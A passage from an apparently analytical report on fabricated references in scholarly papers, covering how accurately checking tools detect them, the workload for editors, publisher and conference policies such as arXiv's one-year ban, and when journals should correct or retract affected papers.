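Two teams ran much larger tests that included their own programs. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from real manuscripts and other scholarly sources. The team's program caught 444 of the faulty references (95%) and flagged 149 of the correct ones (5%). GPTZero's commercial checker caught 72% of the faulty references and flagged 47% of the correct ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 78% and flagged 48%.

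GPT-5.2 had not flagged any of the 3,586 correct references in the same team's set of artificial examples. References in real manuscripts are messier, and Shi and colleagues found that chatbots told to search did not reliably do so. This is a problem for *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a paper on marking dissertations, which advises that a structured procedure in an ordinary chatbot can do about as well as expensive tools. When Li and colleagues gave PDFs to a newer model, GPT-5.5, it wrongly flagged only 5% of real references as hallucinated. Some of that improvement may be because they took their references from clean database records.

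Of 957 references that conference organisers had judged to be fabricated, CiteTracer labelled 929 "hallucinated" and the other 28 "potential", so none passed as real. That set contained no sound references, so it cannot measure false alarms. Li and colleagues also made a set of 1,000 biomedical references with errors they introduced deliberately, and CiteTracer classified 97.5% of the references correctly. They have not yet tested it on errors that occur naturally in medical papers.

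### What an editor would face

Most references are real, so even a check with a low false-alarm rate can flag more real references than fabricated ones. Suppose a publisher screens 1,000 manuscripts with 50 references each. At the 0.27% fabrication rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in 2025, 135 of the 50,000 references would be fabricated and 49,865 would be real.

The table applies the error rates from the tests to those numbers. The last row adds a second check of every flagged reference, assuming this check clears 95% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 5% of the fabrications.

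| Screening method | Fabricated references found | Missed | Sound references flagged | Share of flags that are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker, at its rates in the GESIS test | 131 | 4 | about 25,300 | 0.5% |
| HalluCiteChecker, at its rates in the GESIS test | 74 | 61 | about 14,000 | 0.5% |
| Shi and colleagues' program, at its rates in their test | 128 | 7 | about 2,570 | 5% |
| Shi and colleagues' program plus a second check | 122 | 13 | about 130 | 49% |

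At RefChecker's error rates, an editor would have to check nearly 200 flags to find one fabricated reference. RefChecker's 47% precision in the GESIS test depended on a third of the references being bad. HalluCiteChecker raises slightly more than half as many false alarms as RefChecker but also finds only slightly more than half as many fabrications, so its precision is the same.

The program by Shi and colleagues is more practical than RefChecker. If someone spends five minutes on each flag, the second check takes about 225 hours, or less than a quarter of an hour per manuscript. The editor would then send authors about 250 queries, half of them about real works. At RefChecker's rates, the second check would take more than two hours per manuscript. Russinovich and colleagues put the software cost of one large RefChecker scan at about four cents a paper.

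The second check helps only if it fails in different ways from the first. If a program missed a paper because its databases don't cover the regional journal that published it, searching them again won't help, but a person may find the paper on the journal's website.

Submitted manuscripts probably contain more fabricated references than published papers. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that his company's tool flags about ten times as many potential problems when publishers use it on submissions. If 2.7% of references were fabricated, a third of those flagged by Shi and colleagues' program would be fabricated, even without a second check.

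The false-alarm rates in the GESIS test also seem too high for a carefully configured tool. In the conference papers that Russinovich and colleagues scanned, RefChecker usually labelled fewer than 1% of references as likely hallucinations, so it cannot have mislabelled half of the sound ones. That scan ignored differences in year or venue and ran a further web search for unresolved cases. GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 references it screened for ICLR, an AI conference, or 1.3%, far below its 47% in the test by Shi and colleagues.

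Much of the difference must come from what counts as a flag. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, reports running RefChecker on 26 of its own references. The program found no errors and gave 19 warnings, all about preprints that had since been published or different forms of a venue's name. An editor who counted warnings as well as errors would investigate up to 19 sound references in that paper instead of none.

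Tay had a similar experience with another checker, Scholar Sidekick, which flagged 7 of 100 references as particularly suspicious, though all seven were real. The false alarms came from titles that changed between versions of a paper, missing DOIs, wrong details such as the first author, and damaged titles, such as "Cite Unseen" exported as "Unseen".

A journal can measure the tool's false-alarm rate by running it on a few dozen papers the journal published in 2019. Language models cannot have caused any fabrications in those papers, so nearly every flag will be a false alarm. This test would be more useful than any published test because it would reflect the journal's own subject and reference style.

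### Counting flags per manuscript

An editor can also check manuscripts with many flags first. At the false-alarm rate of Shi and colleagues' program, 93% of manuscripts with 50 sound references would have at least one flag, so a single flag is almost no evidence of a fabricated reference. If the errors were independent, only about one such manuscript in 1,000 would have nine or more flags. They are not fully independent, since misreading a PDF can produce a whole page of errors, but a person can spot that quickly.

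In Sakai and colleagues' study of language-processing conferences, every paper with nine or more unmatched references cited a nonexistent work, compared with 5% of papers with only one unmatched reference. Most affected papers have just a few fabricated references, so checking only manuscripts with that many unmatched references would miss them. The threshold is still a good way to decide which manuscripts to check first.

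The Lancet audit had a far lower false-alarm rate, fewer than four per million references. At that rate, a publisher would see one false flag in about 5,400 manuscripts of this size. But the audit skipped references without a PMID and, as Practical Neurology notes, did not measure recall. If only about 4% of fabricated references have a PMID, as the comparison with Zhao and colleagues suggests, the same method would check five or six of the 135. The method also suits published papers better than submissions, because publishers often add PMIDs during production.

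That trade-off was reasonable for an audit meant to count fabrications without wrongly including thousands of real papers. An editor can accept more false alarms because the manuscript is still confidential and the author can answer a mistaken query in a few minutes.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

A reference can pass all of these checks and still not support the sentence that cites it. Baethge and Jergas found that 8.0% of quotations in medical papers seriously misreport their source. At that rate, if each of the 50,000 references in the example is cited for one statement, about 4,000 statements seriously misreport their source, thirty times the number of fabricated references.

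Mohammad Hosseini considers flawed AI-generated citations of real work a bigger problem than invented ones. He told Retraction Watch that "we are far from being able to even detect" the flawed ones. The 8.0% figure comes from papers published before language models were widely used, so it supports his view of the problem's size but does not show that AI has made the problem worse.

Unsupported claims can spread for years. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) cites a study by Greenberg that followed a claim about muscle damage through a network of 242 papers. The claim gained authority through repeated citation, without supporting data.

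Their own program, RefVerifier, is one of the few designed to check a whole manuscript for such claims. It finds each sentence with a citation, identifies which part of the sentence the citation is supposed to support, and searches for a free copy of the cited paper. A language model then picks out the relevant passages and labels the claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or lacking enough information to judge. The reviewer sees the manuscript beside the passages and makes the final decision.

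The program took a median of 11 minutes per paper. In a test on eight manuscripts, its ratings matched a human judge's on 71% of 145 citations. Most of the mismatches were citations that the program rated "partially supported" and the human rated "supported". On a separate set of biomedical citations, the program's accuracy was 73% when the researchers supplied the right passages, but at best 64% when it had to find them itself.

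Access to full texts is the larger obstacle in medicine. RefVerifier found full texts for 86% of computer-science references but only 35% of biomedical ones, mainly because of paywalls. A publisher with subscriptions could retrieve more of them.

By a rough calculation, a medical paper with 60 cited claims would contain about ten that misreport their source, at the 16.9% rate that Baethge and Jergas found for all misreporting. With full texts for 35% of the references, the program could check 21 claims, including three or four of the ten. If it correctly judged 71% of both accurate and inaccurate claims, it would catch two or three of the misreported claims and wrongly flag about five accurate ones.

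A program can now find some of these citations, so Hosseini is a little too pessimistic about detection, but he is right that nobody can yet screen for them reliably. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, also describes automatically checking whether a source supports a claim as an open problem. Tay mentions another tool, SemanticCite, which sorts citations into similar categories, but Mocan and colleagues note that a user has to supply each claim separately.

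For now, an editor has to choose which claims to check against the text of the cited source. Jung and colleagues recommend starting with those that could affect treatment. In their field, diseases of the gut and liver, that means statements about how often to monitor patients, when to operate through an endoscope, who should receive a transplant and how to treat cancer. They have not yet tested their procedure, so nobody knows how much work it would take.

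### One reference, checked to the end

Suppose a manuscript cites the experiment by Linardon and colleagues for the claim that nearly two thirds of the references GPT-4o supplies are fabricated or inaccurate. The DOI opens a 2025 article in *JMIR Mental Health*, and its title and all six authors match the reference. The reference passes an existence check, which covers only these details.

The editor then reads the abstract. Its conclusion refers to "nearly two-thirds of citations being fabricated or inaccurate", so a person or program that checks the claim against that sentence will accept it. But according to the results, a few lines earlier, 35 of 176 references were fabricated and 64 of the remaining 141 had errors. That makes 99 faulty references, or 56%.

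The claim is also too broad, because all the references came from six reviews of mental-health topics that GPT-4o wrote in June 2025. The share of fabricated references ranged from 6% for depression to 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The editor should ask the author to write that 56% of the references in six mental-health reviews were fabricated or inaccurate, but the entry in the reference list needs no change.

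## Who checks now, and under what rules

Topaz and colleagues make four recommendations in the Lancet letter, as Retraction Watch summarises them:

1. Publishers should check references automatically when a manuscript arrives, before peer review.
2. Indexing services should add integrity data to their records, so that a warning travels with a reference.
3. Research-integrity databases should track fabricated references.
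4. Publishers should screen papers they have already published, and correct or retract those whose conclusions a fabricated reference compromises.

Several publishers and conferences have adopted the first, most of them before the letter came out. Progress on the other three is harder to establish.

### What moderation and peer review let through

The main argument for automatic checks is that people who aren't looking for fabricated references rarely stop them. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and estimated that 78.8% of the nonexistent works cited in submissions got past moderation. The moderators do not audit reference lists, so most of the other 21% were presumably in papers they rejected for different reasons. If rejected manuscripts always had 4.5 times the fabrication rate of accepted ones, as in August 2025, they contained about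 a fifth of the fabricated references but only 6% of all references.

Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing untraceable references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the false references remained after the journals' editing, peer review and copyediting. Even the most-cited tenth of journals had some, so readers cannot rely on a journal's prestige.

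The 85.3% may somewhat overstate the share of fabricated references that journals miss. Some untraceable references are real works that the databases lack, and authors had no reason to remove those. If half were real and all of those stayed in, journals would have removed 29% of the fabricated ones, not 15%. The figure also excludes preprints that were rejected over their references and never published elsewhere.

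Grounded AI's experience seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its software flags about ten times as many potentially problematic references in submissions as in published papers, which Naddaf and Quill take as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion of them. But the company compared two different sets of papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues followed the same papers from preprint to journal. Suppose a journal accepts a quarter of its submissions, and the rejected ones have 4.5 times the fabrication rate of the accepted ones, as on arXiv. Submissions would then have 3.6 times the rate of published papers even if nobody at the journal had checked the references. Many of the flags are also for wrong details in references to real works, which copyeditors and their software routinely fix.

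So the tenfold drop could have occurred even if journals catch few fabricated references in the papers they later publish. Some of the rejected manuscripts will also appear in other journals with the same references.

### What publishers do with a submission

Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, has built its own AI tool to check manuscripts on arrival. Elena Vicario, the publisher's head of research integrity, says about 5% of manuscripts show a potential problem with references, including citations of irrelevant or retracted work. She says some of the flagged references turn out to be fine.

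Alison Johnston's figure for the *Review of International Political Economy*, a Taylor & Francis journal, is much higher, with 25% of some 100 submissions rejected in January 2026 because of fake references. With so few manuscripts, the underlying rate could be between about 17% and 35%. The journal is also in the social sciences, where Zhao and colleagues found far more untraceable references than in medicine, so a medical editor should not expect to reject a quarter of submissions.

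IOP Publishing, which specialises in physics, runs Grounded AI's software on submissions to all the journals it owns. In May 2026, Renee Hoch of PLOS told Retraction Watch that the publisher was still "exploring options for system-wide reference integrity screening". Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley told Naddaf and Quill that they check references during screening and editing. Yet each of them had more than five publications in *Nature*'s sample with references that the journalists could not validate.

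*The Lancet* screens its own submissions too. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor responsible for research integrity across the Lancet journals, described the process to 林 in July 2026. Software looks for duplicated text and for references that it cannot verify in databases. Editors run further checks later and look up any reference that seems doubtful.

Kleinert said that current tools cannot always identify highly realistic AI-generated references. This is true of software that judges whether a reference looks invented, but a title search misses a realistic fake mainly when the fake title closely resembles a real one or is already listed in Google Scholar.

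Publishers differ most in what they do once they have confirmed a fabricated reference.

| Publisher or journal | What happens to the submission |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | It withdraws the submission. |
| The Lancet journals | They reject it, even after initially accepting it, and may contact the authors' institution if the problem is widespread there. |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | It rejects the manuscript and bars the authors from resubmitting it. |
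| Taylor & Francis | It returns the manuscript to the author, and usually rejects it if more than a small share of references are affected or the paper's integrity suffers. |
| Sage | It may turn the manuscript down, or let the authors revise it if the conclusions still hold and nothing points to wider misconduct. |
| Wiley | It may ask the author to clarify minor issues. |

An author with one invented reference in the introduction could therefore have the submission rejected at Springer Nature but be asked to revise it at Sage. Rules can also differ within a publisher, since Johnston's rule is stricter than Taylor & Francis's general policy.

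### Indexes, databases and common rules

The second recommendation would help readers of papers that are already published. PubMed has no record for a work that does not exist, so it would have to put the warning on the record of the paper that cites it. Crossref could mark the individual reference, because many publishers deposit their reference lists there. A systematic reviewer who downloaded the list would then see the warning next to the false reference.

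Such a warning would be public, so it would need a higher standard of proof than a private query to an author. Marking every reference on the Lancet audit's final list would wrongly label an estimated 360 real ones. It is unclear whether PubMed or Crossref has taken up the idea.

It is also unclear whether the Retraction Watch Database, the main public record of retractions, has begun tracking fabricated references separately. A separate category would have covered few of the 2,810 affected papers at the time of the audit. Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of them, so at most about 56 could have been listed. A useful register would have to include papers that nobody has corrected or retracted, and someone would have to check each one and handle authors' objections.

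The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) set standards that many medical journals follow. In January 2026, four months before the letter, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations and revised its guidance on scientific misconduct. COPE also advises editors on difficult cases. Its retraction guidelines of September 2025 cover undisclosed use of AI and citation manipulation, according to Library Learning Space (2025). AcademicJobs' *Understanding the COPE Forum and Its Focus on Citation Practices* reports that COPE held an online forum on citation integrity on 22 June 2026.

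None of this had produced an agreed procedure by July. Kleinert, whose journal belongs to both bodies, told 林 that publishers still needed to work together to improve detection and agree on what to do when they find fabricated references.

### Screening what is already in print

Outsiders do much of the known screening of published papers. Michał Wójcik, who recently finished a doctorate in neuroscience in Berlin, uses Python programs to sample references from Crossref and look for mismatched details. Naddaf and Quill report that Wójcik has found more than 500 papers with DOIs that do not work or do not match, checked them by hand and posted them on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. The five publishers in *Nature*'s analysis said they would investigate the papers it flagged, and Taylor & Francis was already investigating some of them. Topaz and colleagues want publishers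 to search their own archives rather than only respond to lists that others draw up.

Checking flagged references by hand would cost far more than running the software. Russinovich and colleagues paid four cents a paper for a large scan, and at that rate it would cost about $100,000 to run a checker on all 2.47 million papers in the Lancet audit. The program by Shi and colleagues would flag two or three references per paper at the error rates in their test. At five minutes each, checking those references would take about 550,000 hours, or some 300 years of full-time work. Publishers could greatly reduce this work by starting with papers from mid-2024 onwards that have several flags, but they would miss many papers with a single fabricated reference.

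### Conferences

Computer-science conferences have adopted stricter rules than most journals. They review thousands of papers on a fixed timetable, which leaves little time for long correspondence with each author.

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects the paper without further review. For its 2026 conference, it used software to flag papers that might have a lot of AI-generated text, but acted only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence of a problem. Peer reviewers who posted very poor reviews, including ones with hallucinated references, could have their own submissions rejected.

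GPTZero also scanned the references in the submissions, and the organisers told Naddaf and Quill that it flagged references in around 1,000 manuscripts. It screened 700,000 references in all. If manuscripts averaged 40 references each, there would be about 17,500 manuscripts, and roughly 6% would have been flagged, close to the share at Frontiers. The organisers rejected manuscripts in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but would not say how many.

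The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found many of its cases much later, after it had accepted the papers. Reviewers had already spotted nonexistent references in some submissions to its 2026 conference, and the organisers rejected those. They then ran an automated check on the final versions of accepted papers, had experts confirm every flagged reference, and found over 100 papers citing nonexistent works. ACL rejected all of them, while acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans. Its executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

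Those papers had passed peer review, so ACL's experience supports checking references before review starts. An earlier check would have saved the reviewers' time and given authors a chance to fix the problem before it put an accepted paper at risk.

EMNLP, another conference on language processing, moved its check forward after Sakai and colleagues found that it had accepted more than 100 affected papers in 2025. GPTZero says its software will now check every reference in every submission, and that senior programme committee members will verify the flags. A paper with any unverifiable reference may be rejected, and all its authors may be barred from EMNLP 2026 and 2027. The word "unverifiable" is worrying because it could cover a real report that exists only on paper. The committee should ask the author for a copy before imposing a two-year ban.

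NeurIPS had not settled on a policy in January 2026, when the affected papers from its latest conference became known. Its board said it was monitoring how authors use language models, according to the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026).

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced the best-known penalty. arXiv will ban authors for one year if they submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. After that, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Dietterich's examples of such evidence, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to change a summary. Tay points out that Dietterich announced the penalty on X rather than on a formal arXiv page, though Dietterich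 also explained it in an interview with *Nature*.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version of the policy to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year is up. Only some, depending on the offence, must then submit peer-reviewed work, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers. Sigurðsson said the policy enforces existing rules. An algorithm finds suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses.

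arXiv normally holds every co-author responsible, provided that all of them agreed to be listed. It makes an exception for physics collaborations with thousands of members, and relies on the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper. Suspending thousands of physicists over one reference would be absurd, but the same reasoning applies to a team of five in which one person compiled the bibliography.

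Dietterich's justification was that unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". That goes too far as a judgement on an individual paper. Topaz's own commentary reached a journal with an invented reference, but that is no reason to dismiss the rest of it. The justification is more reasonable as a rule for moderators with very little time, because they can quickly confirm that a reference doesn't exist, and such references often accompany other faults.

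The evidence may also be less conclusive than the policy implies, because authors can copy a nonexistent work from another paper's reference list without using a language model. ACL avoids this problem by applying its rule whether a person or a model made up the reference.

Enforcement is the larger problem, as Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, pointed out in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Staff have to judge each case and answer appeals, a lot of work if thousands of affected papers arrive each year. If arXiv punishes only a few, authors have little reason to change their habits.

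Zhao and colleagues estimated that 3,353 fabricated references appeared on arXiv in August 2025. Even if affected papers averaged three each, that would be about 1,100 papers in a month. At an hour per case, including appeals, arXiv would need seven full-time staff just to handle these cases.

arXiv does not seem to have spare capacity for moderation. About 300 volunteers moderate some 1,000 papers a day, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet relaying a report in *Nature*. Submissions reached 40,000 in September 2026, up from about 30,000 a month between March and July. Gault (2026) reports that they had doubled in two years. On 1 October, arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland objected that co-authors could get round the limit by taking turns to submit. Dietterich said that arXiv was testing moderation tools based on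 language models but was far from deploying them.

The surge in September shows that the ban did not reduce the number of papers, but not whether authors had begun checking their references more carefully. Someone could find out by comparing how the rate of untraceable references changed after May 2026 on arXiv and on a preprint server that kept the same rules.

### The cost for small journals

A small journal can afford the software but may struggle to find time to check what it flags. For a journal that receives 200 manuscripts a year with 50 references each, the software would cost around $8 at the price of the RefChecker scan. At the error rates Shi and colleagues measured for their program, checking the flags by hand would take about 45 hours, and the editor would then send about 50 queries to authors. Forty-five hours is not much for a publisher with an integrity team, but it is more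 than a working week for an academic who edits the journal unpaid.

Authors could do some of this work themselves. The French research agency CNRS gives its scientists a free program called bibCheck, which looks for nonexistent and retracted references. Cabanac helped develop it. CheckIfExist is free to everyone. A journal could ask authors to run one of these programs and explain each flag when they submit. Authors know where they found each source, so they can resolve a false alarm faster than an editor can.

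One commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggests requiring a DOI for every reference, or an ISBN or web address if it has no DOI. This would make checking faster, but references would still need checking because an invented one can carry a working DOI.

A shared checking service would help small journals most. Crossref already receives reference lists from many publishers, so it could in principle check new ones centrally and report problems to the journal, and editors wouldn't each need to set up a tool. If only the large publishers check, authors they reject can try journals that don't. Natalie Khalil, who founded the AI peer-review company Reviewer3, made the same argument about preprints, saying that papers arXiv rejects become another platform's problem.

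### Careless and dishonest authors

Most of these rules depend on what is in the reference list, because editors can rarely establish the author's intent. IOP Publishing describes the same difficulty with citation manipulation, the arranging of citations to inflate someone's record. In an article for ALPSP, a publishers' association, it says it rarely sees direct evidence of intent and has to rely on patterns that look concerning but are hard to prove.

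Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who studies paper mills, welcomed the arXiv ban because she sees it as aimed mainly at the mills and not at legitimate authors, who can appeal. But paper mills may evade the ban more easily than other offenders. They can run the same free checkers before submitting and remove whatever gets flagged. Banning one customer also doesn't stop them from selling papers to others, and Sigurðsson says that some submitters already list people as authors without their knowledge.

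An honest researcher who gets caught cannot keep publishing under another name. Bans are also likely to fall mostly on newcomers, because untraceable references are more common in papers by small teams and authors with short publication records. These authors will find it hardest to get a paper into a peer-reviewed venue after a ban. Severe penalties may discourage authors from reporting a false reference they find in their own paper after posting it.

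Some punishment is informal and cannot be appealed. Another commenter on the Retraction Watch article, a peer reviewer who reports finding fabricated references every week, keeps a private list of authors and journals they no longer trust.

Strict liability has some merit because checking whether a reference exists takes minutes, every author can do it, and excusing carelessness would give a paper mill's customers an easy defence. These reasons justify returning or rejecting a manuscript, since the author can correct the list and resubmit, but they are weaker grounds for excluding someone for a year or two over a single reference. Taylor & Francis's approach, which bases the response on how many references are false and how much they matter, is fairer to careless authors. Longer bans would then be reserved for people who submit many fabricated references or keep doing it after a warning.

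## Deciding between correction and retraction

When Topaz's team did the audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing. Only about 45 of the 2,810 had a notice of any kind.

The main reason is probably that hardly anyone had noticed the false references. Going by the audit's published rates, about three quarters of the affected papers had come out since January 2025, and some were only days old. A few journals may also have fixed a reference list without announcing it. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) warns against such "stealth corrections", which leave readers of the earlier version unaware of the change.

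### What each notice does

A correction is a public notice, linked to the paper, that explains what was wrong and what the journal has changed, but leaves the paper's findings in place.

An expression of concern warns readers about a paper while the journal or publisher is still investigating. In *Expression of concern* (2026), Frontiers said it knew of concerns about the "reference reliability" of a paper on joining the ureters to the bowel. It said its research-integrity team was investigating and it would update the notice afterwards.

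A retraction withdraws the paper. The text normally stays online, marked as retracted, but readers should no longer rely on it. Journals retract papers for honest errors as well as for fraud, so a retraction is not in itself a finding of misconduct. A journal can also retract a paper and publish a corrected version in its place, as *The Lancet* did in 2015 with the China PEACE study.

### Retracting every affected paper

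In a commentary published with the audit in *The Lancet*, Howard Bauchner, a former editor of *JAMA*, and Frederick Rivara, a former editor of *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Retraction Watch quotes them as saying that authors "incur responsibility for the entire content" of their paper. They also say retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully.

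Their rule is easy to apply because an editor only has to establish that the cited work does not exist, and needn't judge the author's motives or the reference's importance.

Authors are responsible for a false reference, but that alone does not determine whether the journal should correct or retract the paper. They are also responsible for a wrong number in a table, and journals usually correct such errors.

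Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught as well as on the penalty. By February 2026, publishers had responded to only about one in 60 of the affected papers in the audit. With so few responses, a harsher penalty would probably change authors' habits less than routine checking would. A harsher penalty would also give authors who find a false reference in their own published paper a strong reason to keep quiet.

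The rule could also do harm. If 1% of biomedical papers from 2025 have a fabricated reference, which is probably an underestimate, journals would have to retract about 8,000 of that year's papers in the audit's open-access subset alone. Some would be sound clinical studies with one false reference in the introduction. Systematic reviewers would then leave out these studies' results, and that omission could mislead doctors more than the false reference did.

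### What the reference supports

David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, disagrees with Bauchner and Rivara. He told Retraction Watch that the decision "depends on the role the citation plays in supporting the results of the study". Topaz would also retract a paper when the false references are central to its conclusions. He thinks a correction may be more proportionate for papers with one or two incidental false references, which are most of the papers his team found.

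Mohammad Hosseini told Naddaf and Quill that a journal must at least publish a correction, even if the findings are unaffected and the authors disclosed their use of AI.

This approach is better than automatic retraction because it considers how the false reference affects the paper. But a false reference can cast doubt on the rest of the paper even if no conclusion depends on it. Cohen and Yagel (2026) write in *Did you cite your sources?* that hallucinated references call into question the basis and validity of an author's work. Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that such references more often reflect broader problems with the content. His company corrects a paper when the authors can document how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and can show that the rest is reliable.

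Graf's policy puts the burden of proof on the authors, which seems right because they have the drafts and the data. Their assurance alone should not be enough. Retraction Watch's *University dean's attempt to correct a paper turns into a retraction* describes a paper that cited retracted articles rather than invented ones. The authors said its conclusions were unaffected and offered the journal a correction, but the journal retracted the paper against their wishes.

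### When a false reference is misconduct

Resnik and Hosseini argue that an invented reference can be research misconduct under US federal rules if references serve as the paper's data. The rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and fabrication applies only to data or results.

The US Office of Management and Budget defines research data as recorded facts that scientists commonly accept as necessary to validate findings. References are not normally data, but Resnik and Hosseini think that cited papers can meet this definition in review articles and in bibliometric studies, which measure patterns in the literature itself. They imagine a systematic review that finds a particular drug reaction in five of 100 articles. If a chatbot invented those five articles, the review's author has reported made-up data.

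To prove misconduct, an institution must also show that the author departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The US Public Health Service defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Since chatbots are known to invent references, Resnik and Hosseini consider it reckless to use one without checking its output.

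Resnik and Hosseini's argument works for the review they imagine, but it applies to few of the papers in the audit. Only about 520 of the 2,810 were reviews, and some of the false references in those probably support background remarks rather than findings. They also cite a European Union definition of research data as similar to the American one, but the European one covers documents "other than scientific publications", so it fits their case less well.

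Recklessness is hard to prove, too. Topaz checked the references in his own commentary and still missed a false one, which is carelessness at worst. Resnik and Hosseini acknowledge that only a few misconduct findings have been based on recklessness alone.

Renee Hoch of PLOS holds that misconduct involves intent and that institutions must judge it. Resnik and Hosseini also leave the judgement to institutions. The main difference is that recklessness is enough under the US rules, so an author need not have meant to deceive anyone. *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction*, a critique of a bioethics commentary that appears to contain invented references, states that COPE treats falsified references as serious misconduct. "Falsified" usually implies a deliberate act, so this doesn't settle what to do about careless authors.

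An editor can decide whether to retract a paper without settling any of this, because the decision depends on whether readers can rely on the paper. PLOS does not presume misconduct, yet its journal *PLOS ONE* retracted a study of blended learning in 2024. According to Resnik and Hosseini, 18 of the study's 76 references were hallucinated.

### Whether the authors read what they cite

A peer reviewer who commented on Retraction Watch's article called fabricated citations "black and white evidence" that the authors have neither read the works they cite nor written the paper. If that were true, it would justify retraction even when the false reference is trivial.

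Nobody can have read a work that does not exist, but the authors may have read a real paper whose citation a chatbot then replaced. The retracted *PNAS* commentary is an example, according to its authors. A commenter on a Retraction Watch (2026) article describes asking a language model to convert citations from one style to another. The model added nonexistent works to the bibliography, and the draft's peer reviewers did not notice.

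The argument would also justify retracting far more papers than its supporters may intend. Authors often cite real papers without reading them, and journals don't retract papers for that. Another commenter asked whether journals should also retract papers whose authors had skimmed an abstract and cited the work for something it does not support, and someone replied that they should. That answer is consistent, but authors misreport their sources so often that journals would have to retract most papers.

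Editors can test the suspicion by asking the authors for the source they actually used. Reference managers usually record when a user added each paper, which helps distinguish a source the authors read while writing from one they found after the complaint.

### Warning readers first

Guillaume Cabanac, whose preprint appeared in garbled form in the dental paper, thinks a paper with hallucinated citations should not be in the literature. He told Naddaf and Quill that such a paper is "like a plane flying with inexistent bolts". He wants publishers to issue an expression of concern promptly and then decide whether to correct or retract the paper.

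The comparison also supports Resnik's view, since an engineer would want to know which bolts are missing. But Cabanac is right that readers should not have to wait for the full investigation. The editor should first confirm by hand that the reference is false, because even the audit's final list probably includes some real works. If the journal can publish a correction within a few weeks, it may not also need an expression of concern.

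### How five cases turned out

| Paper | False references | What else the paper rests on | Latest reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental study of ChatGPT and carbon emissions | 1 | Its own estimates | Corrected in March 2026 |
| Study of ways to join the ureters to the bowel | 18 of the 30 checked | Records of 46 patients | Expression of concern in June 2026 |
| Perspective on mental health after bowel surgery | 12 of 14 | The author's argument | Under investigation in March 2026 |
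| *DARU* article criticising PubPeer | 5 of 17 | The authors' argument | Editor's note in November 2025, no update a year later |
| Editorial on academic freedom | At least 9 of 31, some of them real works with wrong details | The authors' argument | Retracted in November 2026 |

The dental paper was a good candidate for correction. The corrupted entry corresponded to a real preprint, and Brett Duane, one of the authors, told Naddaf and Quill that the error did not affect the conclusions. Retracting the paper would have done little for readers. The editor should still have checked that the preprint supports the sentence that cites it.

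Choosing between correction and retraction is harder for the ureter study. CIDRAP does not name the paper with 18 fabricated references, but it is almost certainly the one in Frontiers' notice, because the subject, year and type of journal match. That paper, *Comparative analysis of ureteroileal anastomotic stricture rates* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), compares how often two surgical techniques led to a narrowing where the ureter joins the bowel. One surgeon had used the Bricker technique on 18 patients and the Wallace technique on 28.

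Topaz told Retraction Watch that journals should retract papers whose conclusions depend on false references, and he gave the paper with 18 fabricated references as an example. An invented reference cannot change what happened to that paper's 46 patients, but its references matter more than they would in a large trial. The study is so small that one more narrowing among the 18 Bricker patients would raise that group's rate by 5.6 percentage points, so readers have to rely heavily on how the results compare with earlier work.

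So many false references also give an editor reason to ask for the patient records. If the authors can produce the records and the papers they actually used, the journal could retract the article and republish a corrected version. If they can't, it should retract the article without republishing it. Frontiers published its notice eight months after the paper came out, and had not announced a finding by then.

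Retraction is the better choice for the bowel-surgery perspective in the Springer Nature journal *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, because 12 of its 14 references do not exist. Jessica Waite, a librarian at an English hospital, discovered this after a psychologist there asked for help finding two of the references and she found different articles in the journal issues where they should have been.

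The San Francisco psychologist who says she submitted the wrong draft sent Retraction Watch a new list of 21 sources, but the site could verify only four. A third list had 25 sources, all apparently real. She said she had changed only the references and that "all claims remain unchanged".

Some of those claims may well be true, but a correction that put 25 new references under the same text would not show that the text was based on them. The author has also failed Graf's test, because her second list had the same problem as the first and she did not explain why. She could submit a new version, and reviewers could compare each claim with its source.

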